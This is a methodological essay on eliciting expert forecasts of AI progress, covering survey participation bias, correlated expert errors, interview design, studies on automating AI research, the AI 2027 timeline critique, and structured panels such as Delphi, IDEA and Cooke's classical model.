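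They also tried to stop people's opinions from influencing who took part. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it linked to their earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more.

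To test for participation bias, the survey team looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. The survey therefore under-represents people in industry and prominent researchers, two groups an adviser would particularly want to hear from. Among respondents, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the forecast date of high-level machine intelligence. But the groups compared had only 36 to 65 members each, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

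Grace and colleagues found no sign of strong participation bias. Even a skew in who responds as large as the one they measured needn't move the result much. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, a skew of that size would mean that about 18% of respondents did. If people in industry also gave dates ten years earlier on average, this difference of 12 percentage points would move the average date by only 1.2 years.

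The opinions of people who didn't respond could matter far more, and we can't learn those opinions from public information about their jobs. Since 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, the average for the whole list depends mostly on the non-respondents. If their forecast dates were on average ten years later than the respondents', the average for everyone contacted would be 8.5 years later than the survey's.

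Grace and colleagues point out that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so people with a passion for the subject did not dominate the survey. They could still be over-represented, since nobody knows the corresponding share among non-respondents. The figure also means that few of these AI experts were experts on AI timelines.

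### People with something to gain

Company leaders have money at stake in what others believe about AI, as Amodei's remarks to investors before Anthropic's share offering show. A leader who has publicly forecast a date will also find it embarrassing to withdraw it. But leaders also have a reason to forecast later dates, because alarming forecasts can invite regulation.

Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past growth would suggest. The two forecasts describe very different labour markets, though they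 don't directly contradict each other, because Amodei was talking about what could happen.

The leaders of AI companies may know something that outsiders don't, since they see models before release. They may also be extremely self-selected, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon have the strongest reason to start a company that builds it. Or they may be saying what suits their companies. If inside knowledge were the main reason for their forecasts, technical staff who see the same models should make similar ones. An anonymous survey of those staff would be a useful test because they wouldn't be speaking publicly, although those who own shares would still have money at stake.

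The panel partly tests whether a person's profession affects their forecasts. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers compared each pair of professions on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The organisers treat this result as close to chance. This is reasonable because the same people answered many of the questions, so chance differences tend to come in clusters. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be somewhat more than chance usually gives.

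This makes it unlikely that the professions on the panel differ greatly and consistently, for example that economists are far more sceptical than people in the industry. The comparison could easily have missed smaller differences. With groups of 76 and 68, a simple test of averages detects a difference four times out of five only if it is almost half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread) or larger. The result also doesn't show that employees of the leading AI companies are unbiased, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Every panellist also agreed to answer questions about AI each month. If people who find the subject exciting are more likely to agree, all four professions could be biased in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it.

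A separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), found similar agreement. The median academic economist, AI company employee and AI policy researcher all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. But the organisers sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies and start-ups, and their final sample included only 27 such staff. Duplicate names and later exclusions explain some of the difference, but such a small group may differ from other staff in ways that nobody can check.

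### How many opinions a group is worth

People who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues are likely to make the same mistakes, so consulting more of them adds less than it seems to. We can estimate how much less with a simple model. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance (roughly the square of its typical size), and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. When *r* is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help us predict another's, and when *r* is 1, all the experts make the same error.

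For independent experts, the variance of the average answer is one expert's variance divided by *n*, the number of experts. With correlated errors, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The group's average is therefore only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent experts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or 1.8.

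| Correlation of errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,714 forecasts behind Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 would count as about two independent forecasts. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of this kind, because measuring it requires outcomes. The spread of the answers doesn't show it either. If overlooking the same obstacle made every expert's answer 15 years too early, the spread would stay the same.

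The adviser can gain more by interviewing experts from different communities than by adding experts from the same one. Suppose she interviews five experts from each of two communities, and their errors correlate at 0.5 within each community but not at all between them. The ten interviews are then equivalent to 3.3 independent opinions, more than she would get from a hundred experts in one community. Real communities overlap, so the gain will usually be smaller. People from different professions may also share sources and errors, so the panel's finding that professions give similar forecasts doesn't show that they reached them independently.

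### Drawing up the sample

The adviser should begin by writing a rule for who counts as an expert on her question, then list everyone who meets it. Amodei's forecast is about scientific research, so her list needs chemists and biologists who use AI in their laboratories as well as people who build or test AI systems. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* offers a model. For most of its groups of economists, the organisers required a doctorate, a job as an economist, and either a minimum number of citations or a post at a leading institution. To find economists who work on AI, they searched publications, event programmes and institutions' staff lists. Using several sources helps because each misses different people. A list of published authors, for example, leaves out company engineers who don't publish.

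She then sets quotas by employer and by view. With time for 20 interviews, she might reserve five each for AI companies, university AI departments, laboratories in other sciences, and organisations that evaluate AI but don't sell it. The invitation can ask each expert for the probability that her question will resolve "yes". In each group, she reserves at least one place for someone who answers below 10%, one for someone who answers above 50%, and one for someone who has never published a view. Within these quotas, she should draw names at random so that she doesn't favour people she has heard of. She should also track region, because respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the others.

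The quotas should follow whatever divides experts on the question, which may not be the speed of AI progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they expected such AI at different times. On Amodei's forecast, the main division may be over whether AI's success in software will carry over to laboratory work. Quotas by view help the adviser hear the main arguments, but she can't learn from them how common each view is, because she set the proportions herself. If she wants to know what share of experts agree with Amodei, she needs a random sample without such quotas.

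She should record every invitation and its outcome, including refusals, any reasons people give, and unanswered messages. When someone declines, she can draw a replacement from the same group, but she should keep the refusal in the record. She can also ask people who decline for their probability alone, which takes them a few seconds. She can then compare their numbers with the interviewees' to test directly whether the two groups hold different opinions, which Grace and colleagues could not do with public information. A reader of Grace's 2015 post suggested limiting refusals by surveying a group that has met for some other purpose, such as a scientific academy's committee meeting, and getting nearly all of its members to answer.

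Finally, her report to the ministry should say which experts she didn't reach. Suppose she sends 30 invitations to AI companies and gets five interviews, all with people who work on products or policy. Calling them "five experts from AI companies" would be accurate but misleading. She should write that 25 people declined or didn't reply, and that she spoke to nobody who trains the companies' most capable models.

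## Interviewing experts informally

The adviser now has 20 experts willing to talk for an hour each. In an informal interview, the order of the questions matters almost as much as their content. If she opens by telling the experts that Amodei expects Nobel-level research by January 2028, she will learn what they think of his date, but she may never find out what they would have expected without hearing it.

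### From the claim to the confirmed record

She first sends each expert a written invitation that gives the question and its resolution criteria and asks for a probability, without mentioning Amodei or anyone's estimate. Once an expert has answered, she sends a single page that breaks the reasoning behind the forecast into premises. These might be that AI will keep speeding up AI research, that its skill at software will carry over to other sciences, and that laboratories will be able to test its ideas fast enough.

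She opens the conversation by asking the expert to describe a piece of work that would just count as Nobel-level and one that would just fall short, because two people who both answer "20%" may have different events in mind. Then she asks the expert to imagine that it is February 2028 and the forecast has failed, and to say which premise was most likely wrong.

Next, the adviser asks what observation would change the expert's mind, and by how much. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked AI researchers a similar question for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 22 of their 25 transcripts discuss such evidence. Some of the answers are easy to check. One professor named a model that could write 10,000 lines of code, all correct, and a researcher at an AI company was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours. Others named the point at which "researchers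 are not needed anymore", but that is the event itself, so it can't serve as an early sign. The adviser should press for an observation that could be made within a year.

She also asks for a probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold. If an expert gives 80%, 50% and 40%, the product is 16%. If the same expert answered "40%" to the invitation, either the forecast could come true even if one of the premises is false, or one of the numbers is wrong, and she should ask the expert which.

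The interviewer describes other people's arguments and estimates only after she has recorded the expert's own number. If the expert then changes it, she records the new number beside the original, with the reason for the change. She writes up the conversation the same day and sends it to the expert to confirm or correct. She also keeps her first version, because an expert who softens a claim after seeing it in writing may hold it less firmly than it sounded, or may be worried about who will read it.

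### Three sets of interviews on automating AI research

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on the premise that AI will speed up AI research, and three groups have interviewed researchers about it. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D*, describes one-hour interviews in two parts. Owen first asked the researchers about their daily work, what made it hard to automate and what AI would be able to do. He then showed them two test tasks, a small, well-defined experiment and a fault to find in some code, and asked what it would mean if AI could do them unaided.

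Their five-year forecasts differed widely. Two researchers expected AI agents to write and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work about 1.6 times as fast in 2026 as they would without AI. That is already above the bound, although that participant's own work may have changed less.

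The eight experts agreed that AI would take over engineering, such as coding and debugging, before it took over choosing hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about when this would happen, whether partial automation would help much in the meantime, and how much the test tasks mattered. One thought that an AI able to do the small experiment would automate 60% of their own working time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

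Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) covers what might happen after automation. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power for experiments would grow at the usual rate. The summary gives an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times, but the individual answers are more informative:

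| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 years | 1.5 times; 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years' in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' in 0.3 years; 10 years' in 3 to 4 years | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years' in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 to 2 years | 3 times; 5 to 10 times |

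Researcher 1's first answer is below the range in the summary. Researcher 4 expects the gains to run out, while researcher 5 expects them to build on each other. On researcher 4's numbers, the first three years' worth of progress comes ten times faster, but the next seven years' worth takes about another three years, so the speed-up falls to roughly twofold. On researcher 5's numbers, those seven years' worth take at most one more year, so the speed-up rises to at least sevenfold. An interviewer who had asked each of them for a single number would have missed this difference.

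A follow-up question could also have explored a gap in Researcher 5's answers. The interviewers asked about four ways of getting more from the same computing power, such as eliminating bugs and designing better experiments. Researcher 5 expected each to add between 5% and 20%. Even if all four gains multiply, they come to about 1.5 times, far short of this researcher's overall speed-up of 3 to 10 times. The list wasn't meant to be complete, but most of the speed-up must come from something not on it.

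Field and colleagues conducted the most recent and largest of the three studies, in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to this automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

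The main dispute seems to have changed between 2024 and 2025. The researchers Owen interviewed disagreed about when AI would do the engineering, whereas most of those Field and colleagues interviewed assumed it would and disagreed about what would follow. Progress in coding probably explains part of the change. The choice of interviewees may explain the rest, because Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about AI improving itself.

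### What interviews bring to light

The three studies found several reasons a forecast might fail that no track record would reveal and an outsider could easily overlook.

One limit on faster progress is a shortage of computing power. Most of Forethought's researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already queuing. Computing power also came up as a limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews. The most useful remark for the ministry's adviser may be one that a doctoral student made to them almost in passing, since it bears directly on her third premise. The student expected milestones in biology, chemistry and drug discovery to come later than in AI research, because proving that an idea works in those fields can take months or years in a laboratory.

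Experts also know things that nobody publishes. One researcher Owen interviewed spent much of the working week dealing with faults in large computing clusters. Research papers rarely mention this work, so an AI that learned the job from papers would learn little about it. Interviewers can only find out so much, however. Forethought's interviewer promised not to ask for specific details of anyone's current work, and company employees may well need that promise before they agree to talk.

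Sometimes experts find a mistake in the interviewer's question. In Forethought's scenario, computing power kept growing at its old rate, but researchers pointed out that a company with so much AI labour would use it to get more computing power. One also thought it highly unlikely that AI would match people in every respect except speed, since it would probably be much better at some tasks and worse at others.

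Differences in definition can be harder to notice. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. They chose this broad wording to avoid steering people's answers; an earlier definition had required AI that could replace any remote research worker. Someone who thinks a good coding assistant already contributes meaningfully and someone who is picturing AI that replaces all the researchers can both say that such AI is coming soon and mean different things. One company researcher expected the change to be gradual and objected to treating it as all or nothing. To this researcher, asking for a date made little sense until the interviewer had specified a degree of automation.

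### AI 2027 and its reviewers

Forecasters can also ask experts to review a draft, and few have done so on the scale of *AI 2027*. Hundreds of people reviewed the scenario, according to the *About Us* page of AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind it. Those who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. *AI 2027* also drew on more than a dozen role-playing exercises with hundreds of participants, and FutureSearch supplied independent forecasts.

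It is hard to tell what all this changed. One early reader contributed ideas and wrote an alternative branch of the story. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, describes another effect in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He thought AI's time horizon would probably grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling quicker than the last. But he gave similar weight to ordinary exponential growth, because he knew of little empirical support for his view and "a bunch of other people" seemed to disagree.

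During the project, the lead author, Kokotajlo, moved his median for the explosive phase of AI progress from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept 2027 in the title. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, explains that they kept it because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and because the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. The team made the timelines forecast late in the project, mainly to explain its reasoning, and didn't use it to set the story's date.

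In June 2025, two months after publication, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found a serious weakness in that forecast. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. The forecast estimates when AI's time horizon, at 80% success, will be long enough for AI to do an AI researcher's coding. In the faster-than-exponential version, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is therefore

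4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon on that date, whatever the starting point and whatever length of task the forecaster requires. Lifland required ten years. Counting 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which take 37 months. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, it would have arrived only eight months later. With doublings that always take 4.5 months, the same change would cause a delay of more than 13 years. (These figures leave out the model's further adjustments, such as the allowance for AI speeding up research.)

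An infinite time horizon isn't absurd in itself. Lifland argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, and his later model gives faster-than-exponential growth a weight of 90%. But the arrival date depended heavily on the 10% figure, which the authors entered as a fixed number despite having little evidence for it. titotal also found that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code, and that one supporting argument, if valid, supported the opposite conclusion. The authors had argued that growth was speeding up partly because companies now release models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes models appear closer together than they really are, so true progress would be slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument, and his updated model treats the 10% as uncertain. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance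 of titotal's critique but objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

Other outsiders looked for missing considerations rather than mathematical errors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reproduces an exchange with a commentator who had four main concerns about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland replied that the forecast estimated the size of this gap. The commentator had read the forecast and thought it left out two of the four concerns.

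Hundreds of reviewers did not prevent the problem with the curve. According to titotal, some of them saw only parts of the text. The acknowledgements list names but not what each person checked, so a reviewer may have spotted the fault without the authors acting on it. The write-up also contained almost no equations, and "10% less time" sounds harmless until someone works out the sum or tries an absurd starting value. In *The practical value of flawed models*, even a reader who had tried the simulation recalls not seeing quite how odd the curve was, despite distrusting it and setting its probability to about zero.

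How the authors used the forecast probably mattered too. People who review a vivid story tend to comment on the story, and by the time the forecast was ready, a correction that moved the date would have been hard to accommodate. FutureSearch's independent forecasts could test whether the dates were reasonable, but not whether the formula was sound, because a faulty formula can produce a reasonable date. After publication, AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. A forecaster would do better to offer these payments before settling the conclusion, assign a named reviewer to each component, and ask reviewers to test the model with extreme values.

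### How the conversation distorts the answers

Interviewers often bias answers by mentioning a number. Experts who have just heard a date tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Field and colleagues asked people whether they had read *AI 2027* before asking whether they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI without human help. They told anyone who didn't know the scenario that it has AI going from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. Their script used the same order for everyone, so we can't tell from the answers whether mentioning the scenario first had any effect. A typical sign of anchoring is an answer framed around the interviewer's number, such as "a couple of years after that".

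Asking for the estimate first is the simplest remedy, and structured panels have more formal ones. Lifland used another on himself, judging how much harder long tasks are than short ones before looking at what his judgments implied for the curve. The adviser can do the same by collecting the probabilities of all the premises before she multiplies them. She should also avoid telling experts what earlier interviewees said. One of Forethought's researchers was "glad to hear" that others considered computing power a bottleneck, so the interviewer had evidently mentioned their views. If the interviewer did so before the researcher gave any estimates, those estimates weren't independent.

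Politeness is harder to notice because it looks like agreement. An expert who thinks a scenario is silly may still go along with it for an hour and mention the main objection only at the end. When invited to add further thoughts at the close of Forethought's interviews, several researchers pointed out that the scenario ignored the world outside the company, though that may simply have been their first convenient chance to say so. But the script also included a question about ways around every bottleneck and none about what might make those workarounds fail, and a helpful person will usually come up with something. The adviser should ask for objections as persistently as for workarounds, and make criticism part of the expert's task, for example by asking the expert to imagine that a failure has already happened and explain it.

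Experts may also be guarded because of who might read their answers. One participant told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics might lose funding over it, whereas leaders at the company encouraged such discussions. Sceptical participants suspected the companies of exaggerating to please investors. If all these participants are right, academics sound more doubtful than they are and company staff sound more confident, so part of the divide between the two groups could come from what each can comfortably say. The adviser can watch for experts who are vaguer in the confirmed record than they were in conversation, or who attribute a bold view to "colleagues". Anonymity helps if the write-up preserves it. She can also ask for the probability in writing and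 promise to publish it only as part of a group.

People can mistake a well-told story for evidence. A researcher who had left a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remember what AI was like two and four years ago, and remember all the objections that "just turned out to be false". This is persuasive and may be true, but people who have watched objections fail may remember those better than the ones that held up. The adviser should be suspicious if she can retell an expert's account fluently but can't name a fact in it that she could check. In her notes, she can mark each claim as something the expert measured, saw, inferred or heard from others. She can then ask for an equally detailed story in which the forecast fails. If the expert tells that story just as well, the fluency of the first is not a reason to believe it.

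The last distortion comes after the interview, when the interviewer chooses what to quote and how to count answers. According to Field and colleagues' abstract, 17 of 25 participants expect companies increasingly to keep their most capable research systems for internal or government use. In the results section, only half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such systems expected companies to keep them internal. The two counts may rest on slightly different questions, but someone who read only the first would think the view more common than someone who read only the second. One author developed the themes alone, and the language model Claude classified the answers used in the charts.

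Later accounts can also make the views of a small sample seem more widely held than the study showed. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. Only seven of the people in the study worked at such companies at the time, and the paper doesn't claim a consensus among AI researchers. The adviser should have a second person classify the answers without seeing her classification. Beside any quotation, she should print the number of people who held the view it expresses, as Owen does. Publishing every individual estimate, as Forethought did, lets readers check the summary.

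### Are interviews just anecdotes?

Interviews are useful for testing the arguments behind a forecast, though no one can work out the probability of Nobel-level AI from eight conversations, or even 25. To test an argument, one person can be enough. If a forecast assumes that more AI labour means proportionally faster research, a researcher who can show that experiments are already waiting for computing power has found a real flaw in it. That researcher doesn't have to be typical, because other people can check whether experiments are being delayed.

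This defence works only when the dispute is about whether a premise holds at all, though often it is about how much. Nearly everyone Forethought interviewed accepted that computing power would limit progress, yet their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 20 times. Interviews can explain such a spread, but they can't show which end of it is right. The defence also fails if the interviewer starts counting how many experts hold each view, since she didn't choose her sample for that. And it assumes that someone in the interview can see the flaw, whereas a physicist exposed the problem with the curve in *AI 2027* by examining the code.

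A conclusion can also be true even if an argument for it fails. Suppose all 20 of the adviser's experts persuade her that the weakest premise in Amodei's argument is the one about slow laboratory work. She should then trust his reasoning less, but AI could still produce Nobel-level work in mathematics and computer science, where researchers don't have to wait for cell cultures to grow. She has learned from her interviews which question to ask next. To find out whether informed people put the chance nearer 5% or 25%, she has to ask many of them that question in the same way.

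## Asking experts through structured panels

The adviser needs a structured panel (also called structured elicitation) to put the same question to many experts. The established procedures differ mainly in how much experts can influence one another and whether every expert's answer counts equally.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire separately. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the organiser usually reports the median.

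Delphi reduces the influence of status and politeness because participants don't know who gave which estimate. An expert can disagree with a Nobel laureate without confronting them, and can change their mind without embarrassment. The first round also produces independent estimates, which the adviser could get in her interviews only by ordering her questions carefully.

The later rounds bring back some of the anchoring, because experts can start from the group's median. Their answers usually converge, which an organiser can easily mistake for accuracy. If experts move towards the median only because they have seen it, the group has learned nothing. As in her interviews, the adviser should keep the first answers and ask experts to explain any change.

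In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of judgments from people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and many participants were students, so the review is only moderate evidence about panels of specialists.

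The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed, adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a private first estimate. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks for evidence on both sides. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. For a quantity, the protocol asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

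The discussion is mainly for resolving ambiguity. In an interview, the adviser can find out what one expert means by "Nobel-level", but she can't get 20 experts to agree on a meaning. A group can agree on one in an hour, and its members don't have to agree on anything else because their final estimates are private.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 76 people, in eight groups, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second-round estimates were better than the first. The study didn't include ordinary meetings, so it can't show how much of the gain an unstructured discussion would have achieved.

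Discussion seems to clarify questions better than it resolves disputes. Murphy and colleagues left discussion out of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly because debate had generally failed to resolve disagreements in an earlier project on long-term risks.

### Cooke's classical model

Neither Delphi nor IDEA, in its basic form, measures which experts are reliable. An interviewer has the same problem and often relies on reputation or fluency instead. *Expert Elicitation* explains that the problem is hard to avoid because people turn to experts when data are missing, so there is usually nothing to check the answers against.

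Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way round this in the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest and some test questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organiser does or soon will. Experts who do well on the test questions get more weight on the questions of interest.

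For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine of the true values for ten test questions should fall between the first and third numbers.

The calibration score measures how far an expert's results are from these shares. If *n* is the number of questions, *s* the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* the expected share, the organiser first calculates

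statistic = 2*n* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

An empty interval adds nothing. Suppose the true values for one expert fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 in the four intervals. The sum is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.751

Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 15.0. The organiser then uses a standard distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom) to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. That probability, about 0.002, is the expert's calibration score. This expert was badly overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine. An expert whose true values are split 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the four intervals has a statistic of 1.5 and a score of 0.68.

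Small differences in score mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, show that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in an interval. They also describe two experts whose answers differed only in four middle estimates. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the lower interval. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating scores above some threshold, often 0.05, as good, without ranking experts finely above it.

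Experts can get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true values fall inside an expert's ranges, five on each side of the middle estimate, the score is 0.55 however wide the ranges are. The classical model therefore also uses an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range. For one question, it is the sum over the intervals of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is an interval's probability and *r* is its share of the whole range.

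If the quantity is a percentage, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly from 0 to 100 and gets an information score of zero. Answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The organiser averages each expert's scores over the questions. The score doesn't depend on where the truth lies, so a confident expert who is always wrong can still score highly.

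An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Here are the weights for the three experts above, with information scores chosen for illustration:

| True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 17% |

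The overconfident expert gets almost no weight despite giving the most precise answers. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores differ much less, so calibration largely determines each expert's weight. In most applications, experts below a minimum calibration score also get zero weight. The organiser chooses the minimum that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

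### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Experts' judgments need some form of correction. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Averaging the experts' judgments with equal weights corrects much of this miscalibration. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives scores for 33 of these studies, and the equally weighted combination scored below 0.05 in only one. Averaging works partly because experts err in different directions and partly because it produces wider ranges.

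Researchers dispute whether performance weights improve on that plain average. The weights look good on the questions used to calculate them, so a fair comparison needs other questions. The answers to the questions of interest are seldom known in time, so researchers hold back some of the test questions instead. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better than the plain average in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for the weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

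Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the tosses come out half heads and half tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68% just before it is tested on the missing tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast always favours the wrong outcome.

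The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. In real studies, removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from 80% of the test questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later expanded the set to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weights did better in 42. Such a lopsided result would be extremely unlikely if the methods were equally good.

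Both papers judge the methods by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that determines the weights. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall because they were more informative, although their calibration was slightly worse on average (0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights). Someone who mainly wants to avoid false precision could therefore choose equal weights based on the same results.

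Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each question among the members 1,000 times, so that each shuffled "expert" was a mixture of several people. If differences in performance were noise, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 42 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled versions. Chance would produce about half.

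This is good evidence that skill differs. Cooke and colleagues also take it as evidence against equal weights, which goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even if ten or fifteen questions are too few to measure the differences well. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight under at least one selection of 13 of the questions. For seven of the eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the selection.

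For a single best estimate, most of the benefit of combining experts' full ranges comes without performance weights. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' middle estimates had a typical error 1.46 times that of the middle of an equally weighted combination of their full ranges, and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted version. They describe the second result as a 65% reduction in error, but dividing an error by 1.65 reduces it by only 39%. Combining the ranges with equal weights reduces the error by 32%, and performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12%. That last figure overstates the benefit of performance weights because it comes from the same questions used to set them.

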